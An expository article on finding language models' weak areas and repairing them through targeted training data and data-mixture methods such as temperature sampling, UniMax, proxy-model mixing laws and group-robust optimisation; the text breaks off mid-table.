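Clustering test results can't reveal a weakness in an area that the test doesn't cover. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in both the model and the tests. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of separate features (more than 45,000 for Llama 3.1 8B). Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as cooking times in recipes.

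For each test question, the method records how active each concept is, averaged over the question's tokens. It then calculates two numbers for each concept:

coverage = total activity of the concept on the benchmark / average total activity of all concepts

score = sum of (grade × activity) / sum of activity

A coverage of 1 is average for the benchmark, and a coverage near zero means the benchmark barely tests the concept. A concept's score is the model's average grade, weighted by how active the concept is on each question. If a concept has an activity of 0.6 on a question the model fails and 0.2 on one it answers correctly, the score is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%.

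Across ten benchmarks, Llama's lowest-scoring concepts included politely declining inappropriate requests, dates and durations, and palindromes. The benchmarks did not cover 314 of the concepts at all, including regulatory compliance and explaining why the assistant needs more information. In a separate analysis, compilers and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a popular software engineering benchmark.

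A concept that is active on the hardest questions will score low even if the model understands it well, because Bohacek and colleagues don't correct for difficulty. A concept can also score low because it appears in a problem that the model fails for some other reason, as when a recipe's cooking time appears in an arithmetic problem. The most serious limitation for anyone looking for missing data is that a concept the model never learned has no feature, so the method can't detect it.

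### How strongly errors cluster

These methods are worth the effort only if failures are concentrated. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) measured how concentrated they were by having a language model write *filters*, short programs that each recognise one pattern of mistake in another model's output. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in MLIR, a language used in building compilers, it kept calling operations that don't exist. One filter that looked for three of these invented operations caught 35% of the bad outputs. The top three of 20 filters caught 51.7%, and all 20 caught 74.2%.

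That was one of 20 combinations of model and task, and the share that the top three filters caught ranged from 0% to 75.5%. The 0% result was for Gemma 3 12B writing TypeScript. Its code was already valid 95% of the time, so there were only 25 failures to learn from. Clustering may be least informative for strong models because they have fewer failures.

Filters written for one model often missed another model's failures. In MLIR, filters caught on average 69.4% of the failures of the model they were written for but only 24.4% of other models' failures. Training data built around one model's mistakes may therefore not suit its successor. The failures studied are mostly ones that a program can detect, such as code that won't compile, and errors of reasoning may be less repetitive.

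There is some evidence that a frontier model's failures cluster too. *CLASHarness* (October 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, has several checks for each task. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the checks and 28.7% of the tasks. If its failures on individual checks had been independent, it would have passed only 13.8% of the tasks. Twelve of the 15 models showed the same clustering. But a single early mistake can cause several checks to fail, so clustering within tasks does not show that the failed tasks share a topic.

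*FailureScope* (2026) grouped tasks by which models failed them, then shuffled each model's results across the tasks 1,000 times. The real clusters were much more distinct than chance could explain, though some of that structure could arise because some tasks are hard for every model. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for failures, models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures (a correlation of 0.864). Weaker models may fail in more ways, but the clustering algorithm also had more of their failures to divide into clusters.

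Errors cluster often enough to make looking for weak areas worthwhile, but a substantial share of failures will probably not belong to any weak area.

### Causes that look alike

A model's 40% accuracy on a cluster could have at least six causes. They are hard to tell apart from the accuracy alone, and new training data is the right remedy for only some of them.

| Cause | How to check | Can new training data repair it? |
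|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Train on a small amount of varied data from the area and retest | Yes |
| A task beyond the model | See whether more data does little while a larger model with similar training succeeds | Seldom fully; the model may need more capacity, more steps or a tool |
| Tokenisation | Rewrite the input so that it splits into different tokens | Partly; a different tokeniser removes the cause |
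| Wrong labels | Have people mark the questions again without seeing the model's answers | No; correct the labels first |
| Information the model could not have | Put the information in the prompt | Not if it is private or keeps changing |
| A broken test set-up | Read the raw outputs and rerun with another format, length limit or grader | No; repair the test |

Tokenisation matters because a model receives "strawberry" as a few fragments rather than ten separate letters. If it counts the letters correctly when someone puts spaces between them, the fragments were probably the problem. Extra examples can teach it how particular fragments are spelled, but they don't change how words are split. Llama's low score on palindromes may have the same cause.

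Adding the missing information to the prompt also helps when a fact is public but rare, so this check alone cannot rule out scarce training data as the cause. The developer also has to ask whether the fact existed when the model was trained and whether it will stay true. For example, training can teach a model the rules of an obscure sport but not a customer's current bank balance.

Wrong labels caused one of the clearest failures to find an area that new data could repair. When He and colleagues tried to improve a model that judges whether two Quora questions are duplicates, new data brought no tangible benefit. They read the clusters and found that similar pairs had different labels. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were labeled duplicates, while "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" were not. More examples labeled either way would contradict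 some of the existing ones.

A mistaken diagnosis can also do harm. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at inclusive and ethical communication. Nearly a fifth of the prompts in that category were toxic, compared with about 5% overall. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. Training GPT-4 to win those votes would have taught it to comply with toxic requests.

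The developer can check for bad labels, a broken test, missing information and tokenisation problems without training anything, so it makes sense to do that first. Scarce data and a task beyond the model's ability can produce the same wrong answers, so the developer can't tell them apart by reading outputs. To find out which is the cause, the developer has to add data and see whether the model improves.

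### An experiment on rare grammar

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, looked for weak areas in English grammar and tested whether missing data was the cause. They used BLiMP, a test of 67 grammatical constructions. Each item pairs two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, so a score far below that means the model systematically gives the wrong sentence the higher probability.

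The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text, going through the text 20 times. Its average score was 74.8%, but it scored below 50% on nine constructions. For each of the nine, they trained a new model from scratch in the same way, but replaced 1% of the web text with synthetic text. The language model GPT-OSS 120B generated this text as ordinary-looking documents in many genres, from legal notices to poetry, each of which had to include a sentence with the target construction. The million synthetic tokens contained only about 3,000 such sentences, though each was repeated 20 times during training. For a control model, they replaced 1% of the web text with random synthetic text.

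The table gives the results in per cent, including two smaller doses of targeted text.

| Construction | Web text only | Random, 1% | Targeted, 0.01% | Targeted, 0.1% | Targeted, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" after "only" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "There" with "each", "every" or "all" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| "Who" or "what" versus "that", long-distance | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
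| "Ever" in questions | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| "It's herself that Anna criticised" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Questions with a clause as subject | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| Echo questions ("Anna read whose book?") | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| "Which" questions with two joined clauses | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| "The woman who met the boys admired herself" | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

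At the full dose, eight of the nine constructions improved. Six of those ended above 50%, two of them only just, and the other two stayed below it. The ninth fell by three points. In that construction, another noun ("the boys") is closer to the reflexive than the noun the reflexive refers to, and Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the model may need many more examples to learn to ignore the closer noun.

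They chose these nine constructions because the scores were low, so some improvement by luck was likely. The control shows that luck does not explain the improvement. It averaged 32.3% over the nine, slightly below the original model's 35.3%, while the targeted models averaged 56.6%.

The paper reports no repeat runs, which weakens the experiment because random text alone moved some scores by about ten points. The models trained for other constructions can partly make up for this, because they were also scored on the whole test. For all eight constructions that improved, the model trained on that construction scored higher than every other model in the experiment, which would be very unlikely by chance. The size of some gains is much less certain. For example, on questions with a clause as subject, the targeted model scored 52.2%, while a model trained on a different construction scored 49.5%.

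The dose results are also mixed. For "It's herself that Anna criticised", the smallest dose, about 30 target sentences, raised the score from 37.2% to 72.3%, while no model trained on another construction scored above 50.8%. For "ever" after "only", the model given the smallest dose scored 41.9%, but two models trained on other constructions scored higher, so the gain may not have come from the target sentences.

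Adding more ordinary text helped much less reliably. Training the same small model on 10 billion tokens of web text, a hundred times as many, raised its score on "ever" after "only" to 57.8% but left its score on "It's herself" at 36.2%. Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on "It's herself", compared with 78.9% for the targeted small model. The targeted models beat Llama on three of the four constructions compared, by 2 to 29 points, and lost on the fourth. Llama is still much better at grammar overall, averaging 84.2%.

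Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scarce data was the main obstacle for eight of the nine constructions. Their result shows that a little data could remove much of the weakness, which is what a developer most needs to know. It is weaker evidence that scarcity caused the weakness, because they did not count how often the constructions occur in the web text, and added data can fix a weakness that has another cause. They also wrote the synthetic text from templates of the tested constructions, so the gains may not extend to sentences built differently.

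The repairs did little to raise the models' lowest scores. The original model's lowest score on any construction was 20.9%. Only one of the nine targeted models had a higher minimum, at 21.8%, and the model trained on echo questions scored 6.5% on "there" with "each". Average scores generally held steady or rose slightly, so they did not reveal losses like this. Each model received data for only one construction, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer targeted all nine in one model.

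The researchers also didn't test larger models. A model with billions of parameters might learn from fewer examples, or 3,000 sentences might make no difference among trillions of tokens.

### Estimating benefit and harm in advance

Collecting data for every weak cluster can be expensive, and He and colleagues developed Targeted Data Generation in 2023 to choose among clusters before anyone makes new data. The method takes examples that the developer already has from a cluster, trains on some of them together with the original training data, and tests on the rest. It calculates two changes:

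benefit = accuracy on unseen examples from the cluster after the extra training − accuracy before

harm = overall accuracy before − overall accuracy after

A cluster with a high benefit and little harm is a good candidate for new data. A low benefit suggests that the model has already learned what it can from such examples or that the task is too hard for it. High harm suggests a conflict with the rest of the data, as in the Quora questions.

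These estimates showed that one way of clustering worked badly on a second task, judging whether film reviews are positive or negative. When each cluster contained only positive or only negative reviews, the estimated benefit was 13 points and the estimated harm was 19. The model had probably just become more inclined to give every review the cluster's label.

He and colleagues had GPT-3 write examples similar to those in the clusters they had selected, and 12 people spent up to 90 minutes each labelling them. The researchers kept the examples on which the person disagreed with the model being repaired, then retrained that model on these examples mixed with some of its original training data.

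On the film reviews, average accuracy in the two worst clusters rose from 81.5% to 83.0%, and overall accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. To test whether the choice of clusters mattered, the researchers also generated the same amount of data around randomly chosen reviews. That lowered accuracy in the two clusters to 78.9% and overall accuracy to 93.2%.

The other task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy in the ten worst clusters rose from 60.6% to 64.9%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. The paper's text reports an improvement in every cluster, but its results show no change in three of the ten. The lowest cluster score rose only from 51.9% to 53.6%, because one of the unchanged clusters became the new minimum. With an average of 88 examples per cluster, a difference that small could easily be noise.

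The models in this study were small classifiers that choose between fixed labels, and they are now obsolete. Measuring benefit and harm on existing examples is still useful, because it requires only one short training run per cluster and no new data.

### A small trial dose

A developer can use the same reasoning to test any suspected shortage of data. After checking the labels and the test set-up, the developer gathers perhaps a few hundred varied examples from the weak area. Zeng and colleagues saw a clear effect with 128. The developer then trains the model on these examples with several seeds and compares it with a random control on a confirmation set that includes questions unlike the new examples.

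If the targeted version improves much more than the random control, and improves further with more targeted examples, collecting more data is likely to help. If the control improves just as much, the model may only have needed practice with the answer format. If the model improves only on questions that resemble the new examples, the data is too narrow. If accuracy elsewhere falls sharply, the developer should look for conflicting labels before collecting more data.

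A lack of improvement is the hardest result to interpret, because the task may be beyond the model or there may be too little added data. In the grammar experiment, about 300 target sentences raised the score on "there" with "each" only from 23.4% to 25.2%, but ten times as many raised it to 51.8%. It is therefore safer to try at least two amounts, one ten times the other, before concluding that data won't help.

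Repeating pre-training for each trial takes too much compute when the model is large. The developer can instead fine-tune the existing model or pre-train a small one, but neither is a perfect substitute. Fine-tuning shows the effect of data added late in training, when earlier training has already shaped the model's behavior, and a small model may fail at something that a larger one could learn from the same examples.

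## Choosing how much of a rare domain to include

If a trial shows that more data from a rare domain helps, the developer has to decide how much of the training data should come from that domain. The number of training tokens is usually fixed, so every extra token from the rare domain replaces one from another domain.

The weights in a data mixture, one per domain, add up to one. Two simple rules for setting them are *proportional sampling*, which weights each domain by its size, and *uniform sampling*, which gives every domain the same weight. *Temperature sampling* covers the range between them. If nᵢ is the size of domain i, then

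share of domain i = nᵢᵃ / (n₁ᵃ + n₂ᵃ + … + nₖᵃ)

With a = 1 the shares are proportional, and with a = 0 they are equal. Papers usually report the temperature, 1/a. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), lists temperatures from 1.43 (a = 0.7) for the multilingual model mBERT to 3.33 (a = 0.3) for XLM-R and mT5.

Suppose three domains contain 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens, and the budget is one trillion.

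| a | Shares of training | Passes through each domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.7 | 80.5%, 16.1%, 3.4% | 0.9, 1.8, 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 70.3%, 22.2%, 7.4% | 0.8, 2.5, 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 56.8%, 28.5%, 14.7% | 0.6, 3.2, 14.7 |
| 0 | 33.3% each | 0.4, 3.7, 33.3 |

At a = 0.5, the smallest domain accounts for 74 billion training tokens but contains only 10 billion, so training goes through it about 7.4 times. About a fifth of the largest domain goes unused.

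### What repetition costs

Each repetition of a text teaches the model less than the one before. With enough repetition the model *overfits*: it memorises the passages, and its loss on new text from the same domain starts to rise. The number of passes is

passes = share of training × total training tokens / tokens available in the domain

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that repeating training data has diminishing returns, but that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text. Many developers adopted four as a practical limit. However, the experiments repeated the entire dataset, while a developer repairing a weak area repeats only a small part of it.

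Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied this second case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). They trained more than 2,000 models of 101 million to 805 million parameters, mixing a small supply of scarce text, such as German, French, Swahili or mathematics, with general text that never repeated. The best number of passes through the scarce text grew as training got longer and reached 15 to 20. The steady supply of new general text seems to delay overfitting.

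Larger models overfitted after fewer passes but still reached a lower loss. The best share also depends on how long training lasts. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one about five times larger. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so at these shares both models made roughly 20 passes over the German data.

To predict the best share, Sedova and colleagues count repeated tokens at a discount:

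effective tokens = D × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))]

Here D is the number of tokens available, r is the number of passes, and R is a constant estimated from the training runs. If R were 10, then 7.4 passes would be worth 5.7 passes of new text, 20 passes would be worth 9.5, and no amount of repetition would be worth more than 11. A separate term in the loss formula adds a penalty that rises with the domain's share.

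Discounting repeated tokens greatly reduced waste. When the researchers used the mixtures their formula recommended, the median run wasted 26% of its training tokens, meaning that the best mixture would have reached the same loss with 26% fewer. With a formula that treated repeated tokens as new, the figure was 88%.

Broadening the definition of a rare domain can work better than repeating its data. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and trained models on general text plus either the top 1% of pages or a broader selection. After 30 billion tokens, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the top 10%. A developer short of medical text might therefore include slightly less suitable pages before repeating the best ones many times.

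In the three-domain example, 7.4 passes is well within the range that these experiments support, while 33 would be risky, especially for a large model. However, the models were small by current standards, and the researchers measured their loss, not whether their answers were correct.

### Capping the repeats

A value of a that balances the large domains well may repeat the smallest one far too often. UniMax, a method from Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, sets a limit on repetition directly. It starts with the smallest domain and works upwards:

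1. Divide the remaining budget equally among the remaining domains.
2. If an equal share would take the current domain over the maximum number of passes, give it that maximum. Otherwise give it the equal share.
3. Subtract what the domain received from the budget and move to the next one.

With a cap of four passes in the example, an equal share would be 333 billion tokens, but the smallest domain is capped at 40 billion. That leaves 960 billion, or 480 billion for each of the other two. The middle domain reaches its cap at 360 billion, so the largest gets the remaining 600 billion. The final shares are 60%, 36% and 4%.

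The rare domain gets less here than the 7.4% it had at a = 0.5, and most of the share taken from the largest domain goes to the middle one. A cap of one pass would return the rare domain to 1%. A cap prevents waste and overfitting, but it limits the smallest domains first, and these may be the ones the developer is trying to repair.

The cap is still in use. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes models trained with a modified version of UniMax. The models made one pass through the Swedish and Persian data, 1.8 through the Finnish, 4.5 through the Estonian and six through the data for each of the other languages.

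### What oversampling does for rare languages

Languages provide the best evidence on oversampling because they are fairly easy to separate and differ enormously in how much text they have. In the web collection that Chung and colleagues used, English has 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. Sampling with a temperature of 3.33 reduces that ratio to about 31, but over a trillion training tokens it repeats the text in the rarest languages more than 100 times.

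Chung and colleagues compared proportional sampling, temperature sampling and UniMax on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Under proportional sampling, the loss on Yoruba, the rarest language, stayed far above the loss on English, and using larger models did little to close the gap. Under temperature sampling, the largest model clearly overfitted on Yoruba, and a smaller one did too when trained for longer. UniMax narrowed the gap with no sign of overfitting. The losses are only roughly comparable across methods, because each method used its own token vocabulary, which affects the loss.

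On question answering in nine languages, the longer training runs averaged 81.2 with proportional sampling, 82.8 with temperature sampling and 83.1 with UniMax. Shorter runs with caps of one, five and ten passes averaged 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8, and differences that small are a poor basis for choosing a cap.

The scores for individual languages are more informative. English received 47.7% of the training under proportional sampling and 1% under UniMax, but it scored only about 1% better with the larger share. Swahili scored better under UniMax than under temperature sampling, although the model was trained on less Swahili. Yoruba, the weakest language, was not in the test, so it is unclear whether its lower loss led to better answers.

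Even when a test includes the weakest languages, its scores for them can be very noisy. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) used a benchmark with 100 questions per language. Accuracy moved by up to 16 points in Igbo, 10 in Yoruba and 6 in Amharic between one saved version of a model and the next, while scores on German benchmarks typically moved by about one point.

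Two more recent studies found that oversampling hurt performance on the large languages more. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40% of the data, and they divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages, either proportionally or with a temperature of 3.3.

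| Other languages | English loss, proportional | English loss, temperature | English benchmarks, proportional | English benchmarks, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

English benchmark scores fell by about seven points even though the amount of English text had not changed. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get less training under temperature sampling. That does not explain why the loss on English hardly changed, and was even slightly lower with 25 languages. A developer who checked only the loss would have missed the drop in benchmark scores.

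Expanding from 25 to 400 languages with temperature sampling also raised the average loss on the other languages by up to 0.1, while the loss stayed stable with proportional sampling. The researchers attribute this increase to the poor quality of the text in very rare languages. But the averages cover groups of languages and give some more weight than others, so they could hide an improvement in the rarest.

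*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a similar choice for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 languages. In trials, temperature sampling and UniMax both improved performance in the languages with little data but reduced it in English and Russian. The team kept proportional sampling because English and Russian were its priorities. A team with a minimum standard for Thai might have chosen temperature sampling or UniMax based on the same results.

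The Gamayun team also found that the benefit of a larger share depends on the text. Adding Russian text steadily improved the model's Russian, but beyond a certain point extra Chinese text barely improved its Chinese and did more harm to its English. The team attributes this to errors, advertisements and other junk in the Chinese data. In such cases, cleaning the data is likely to help more than raising its share.

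Foroutan and colleagues tested which languages help most when data is scarce. They trained models on Slavic languages and others written in Cyrillic, and gave part of the training to English, Russian or both. The other languages had the lowest average loss when the model trained on both. When English or Russian alone took 60% or more of the training, leaving little for the others, Russian helped them slightly more than English did.

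### Shares too small to teach anything

The rules so far assume that a slightly larger share produces a slightly better model, which can be badly wrong for factual knowledge, as Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*.

They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They mixed these with educational web text, trained models on the mixture, and tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". All models in the main experiment trained on 32 billion tokens.

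A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing from them when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training mixture. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% or less of the mixture, but reached 80% when they made up 40%.

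With biographies at 20% of the mixture, the smaller model's accuracy stayed near zero even after it had trained on 512 billion tokens and seen each biography about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room for information, and training fills it with whatever lowers the total loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the mixture and p the frequency of each fact within them. One more bit of capacity spent on biographies lowers the total loss by r × p. Spent on web text, it lowers the loss by (1 − r) × g, where g shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in the web text. The best use of the capacity includes biographies only if

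r × p > (1 − r) × g

If every fact is equally common, they all pass this point together, and accuracy jumps.

By the same reasoning, larger models should be able to learn rarer facts. In a further experiment, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was roughly proportional to 1/M^1.15, where M is the size of the model. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using the popularity of Wikipedia articles as a rough measure of how often facts appear in training data.

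If a rare domain is below its threshold, raising its share is one remedy, but the researchers tested two others that keep the share fixed and make each fact more frequent:

- **Use fewer facts.** The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from all 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was 23.5% when the researchers kept a random quarter of them and 39.8% when they kept 56.25%. At 62.5% it fell back to near zero.
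- **State the facts more briefly.** For a set of real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation. Adding entries equal to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts learned, and adding 30% multiplied it by 20.

Using fewer facts improves the average by leaving out some people's biographies. This does not help those people, so it is a poor way to set a minimum standard. Brief restatements do not have that drawback.

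The thresholds of 25% to 40% should not worry most developers. They come from small models that had to memorise very large numbers of unrelated facts, and knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help with anyone else's. A grammar rule recurs in thousands of sentences, and in the grammar experiment a share of 1% was enough to improve eight of the nine constructions. Real domains also contain both common and rare facts, which cross their thresholds at different points, so the overall score may rise smoothly. But Gu and colleagues also found a sudden jump when models learned to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to facts.

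Thresholds are another reason to try very different amounts of data from a rare domain before giving up on adding more. Doubling the domain's share may do nothing, but doubling it again may remove most of the model's weakness there.

### Predicting a mixture from small runs

Trying many mixtures on a full-size model would cost far too much, so developers can test them on *proxy models*, small models whose results help predict how a mixture will affect a large one. The usual procedure has five steps.

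1. Choose a few hundred different mixtures.
2. Train a proxy model on each.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the proxies' scores from the mixture weights.
4. Search for the weights with the best predicted score.
5. Train the full-size model with those weights.

RegMix, one of the best-known methods, trained 512 proxies with a million parameters each on mixtures of 17 domains, then fitted a model made of many decision trees. *Data mixing laws* use an explicit formula instead, such as

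predicted loss = c + e^(t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + … + tₖwₖ)

where the developer estimates c and the t values from the proxy runs. Both approaches assume that a mixture that ranks highly for small models will also rank highly for large ones.

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed the RegMix runs with a formula that includes a term for every pair of domains. Several domains that looked weak on their own were useful in combination with others, especially general web text. A developer who scores each domain separately may therefore undervalue a rare one. In their simulation, choosing the trial mixtures more carefully would have made about a quarter of the proxy runs unnecessary.

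In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) use trial mixtures in which almost every domain is either at its maximum share or absent, which makes each domain's effect easier to measure. A simple linear formula then predicts as well as more complicated ones. They tested the method on 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with a separate mixture and model for each benchmark.

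| Method | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Code (MBPP) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 63.2% | 30.4% | 21.4% |
| RegMix | 65.9% | 30.4% | 13.5% |
| Olmix (a mixing law) | 66.7% | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| LinMix | 69.6% | 44.4% | 33.7% |

The gains in code and mathematics are large, though each result comes from a single training run. In mathematics, RegMix chose a mixture specifically because it was predicted to improve GSM8K, but accuracy fell by eight points and the loss on the benchmark also got worse.

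In a different comparison, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested data mixing methods on small GPT-2 models in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*. They reported *perplexity*, a measure based on loss, where lower is better. Uniform weights gave 4.13, which was better than RegMix (4.51) and a data mixing law (4.50), but their own method did best, at 3.09. The ranking evidently depends on the models and data, so a developer should always include proportional and uniform sampling in the comparison.

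A small proxy model may be too small to learn a rare domain that the full-size model could learn, in which case the proxy runs would make the domain look worthless. If the relationship that Gu and colleagues measured held down to a million parameters, a proxy of that size would need facts to appear almost 3,000 times as often as a model with a billion parameters would.

The other problem is repetition. According to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), most methods assume that every domain has enough unique text. Suppose a rare domain has 10 billion tokens and a share of 7.4%. A proxy trained on a billion tokens sees 74 million tokens from the domain, with no repeats, while a full-size model trained on a trillion goes through the whole domain 7.4 times. Some methods therefore limit how much they increase a domain's share. The developer can also imitate the repetition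 by giving the proxy only 10 million tokens from the domain, so that it repeats them 7.4 times too.

*TANDEM* (2026) uses a different procedure to find weights for domains with limited data. It starts with two identical copies of a proxy model and trains both for several steps, one on the training data and the other on the training data plus some held-out data. If the extra data lowers the loss on one domain much more than on others, that domain gets a larger weight. The process then repeats, with both copies again starting from the same point.

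The paper also explains when the choice of weights should matter. If data is so abundant that the model sees each text only once, its loss on the training text is about the same as on new text. Uniform weights are then a valid solution to TANDEM's problem of minimising the sum of the losses on all domains. This result follows largely from counting every domain equally in the objective, and it does not show that uniform weights are best for the weakest domain. If some domains are small and their texts repeat, as in most repairs of a rare domain, training loss is no longer a good guide to performance on new text, and choosing the weights carefully can help.

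### Setting a minimum for each group

Most of these methods optimise some kind of average. *TANDEM* minimises the sum of the domain losses, while RegMix, Olmix and LinMix optimise a single target such as one benchmark. Even when Sedova and colleagues studied two scarce domains together, they judged mixtures by the average loss across both.

Optimizing a mixture for a single target can leave out most of the data. In an experiment with 24 topics, the final LinMix mixture for HellaSwag used only eight, with health, home and hobbies, food and adult content at their maximum shares. That mixture makes sense for a model used only on HellaSwag, but a model trained on it could answer questions about law very badly.

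A developer who cares about worst-group performance can add a minimum standard for each group. In terms of loss, this means setting a limit cᵢ for each group i:

minimise the average loss, subject to L₁ ≤ c₁, L₂ ≤ c₂, …, Lₘ ≤ cₘ

A made-up example shows how much this can change the answer. Suppose a rare domain makes up a share w of the training data and 1% of what users ask. Suppose also that its loss is 2 + 2e^(−20w), and the loss on everything else is 2 + 0.5w.

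| Objective | Share of rare domain | Loss on rare domain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by use | 0% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Rare loss at most 2.5, then average weighted by use | 6.9% | 2.50 | 2.03 |
| Both losses count equally | 21.9% | 2.03 | 2.11 |

The average loss weighted by use is lowest when the model gets no rare data. Requiring a loss of at most 2.5 on the rare domain raises that average only slightly, from 2.02 to 2.04, and improves the rare domain by a very large amount. Weighting both domains' losses equally also protects the rare domain here, but gives it three times the share of training data needed to meet the 2.5 limit. With many domains, an equally weighted average could still allow one to get much worse if several others improved.

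Minimum standards make the prediction harder. The developer needs a separate formula for every group, since a formula for the average can't show which group is below its limit. If no mixture meets every limit, the developer has to find more data, train a larger model or relax a limit. The search also tends to choose mixtures that only just meet the limits according to the formulas, so the developer has to leave a margin. If three groups are exactly at their predicted limits, and each prediction is equally likely to be too high or too low, all three will meet their limits only about one time in eight.

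None of the mixture methods in the LinMix comparison sets a minimum performance level for each group, and neither does *TANDEM*. Their caps limit how much of a domain's data the model trains on, but don't guarantee how well it will perform there. (DoReMi, an earlier method, tries to reduce the largest excess loss in any domain.) These papers therefore don't test whether minimum standards set with small proxies would hold in a full-size model.

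A developer can still try this with existing tools by fitting a formula for each group, rejecting mixtures that miss any limit, and training a larger model on two or three of the rest. If the loss on a rare group hardly changes across the proxy runs, the proxies may be too small to learn it, and the developer should repeat some runs with larger ones before deciding that no mixture can meet the limit.

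## Shifting training weight to whichever group is worst

A mixture chosen from small trial runs usually stays fixed while the full-size model trains. The developer can instead let the weights change during training, so that whichever group the model currently handles worst counts for more. Researchers call this *group-robust optimisation*, or group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimisation"). Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while group-robust training looks for the model parameters θ that

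minimise max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ))

An algorithm that trained only on the worst group at each step could jump from group to group and neglect the rest. The usual algorithm therefore keeps a weight q for each group, with the weights adding up to one, and restates the goal as

minimise over θ, maximise over q: q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + … + qₘLₘ(θ)

The two goals are equivalent, because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the largest loss. The standard algorithm, from Sagawa and colleagues, alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the model:

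1. Measure the model's loss on some examples from the groups.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model, with each group's loss multiplied by its weight.

Here is one update with three groups, equal starting weights and a step size of 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
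| Weight before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Loss | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| e^loss | 2.72 | 3.32 | 7.39 |
| Weight after | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise group C's weight to 0.75, and a fifth would raise it to 0.98. Normally the extra training lowers group C's loss until another group becomes the worst, and weight starts to move to that group. A smaller step size makes these shifts more gradual. Calculating the weights added less than 5% to the training time in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

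### Excess loss and DoReMi

The update gives more weight to groups with a high loss, even when the loss is high only because the text is hard to predict. A list of telephone numbers, for example, will always have a higher loss than a standard legal clause. If no model could get group C's loss much below 2.0, group C would keep most of the weight and the model would gain almost nothing from the extra training.

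The usual correction replaces the loss with the *excess loss*, which is the model's loss on a group minus a reference model's loss on the same group. Suppose the reference losses in the example are 0.9, 0.8 and 1.95.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
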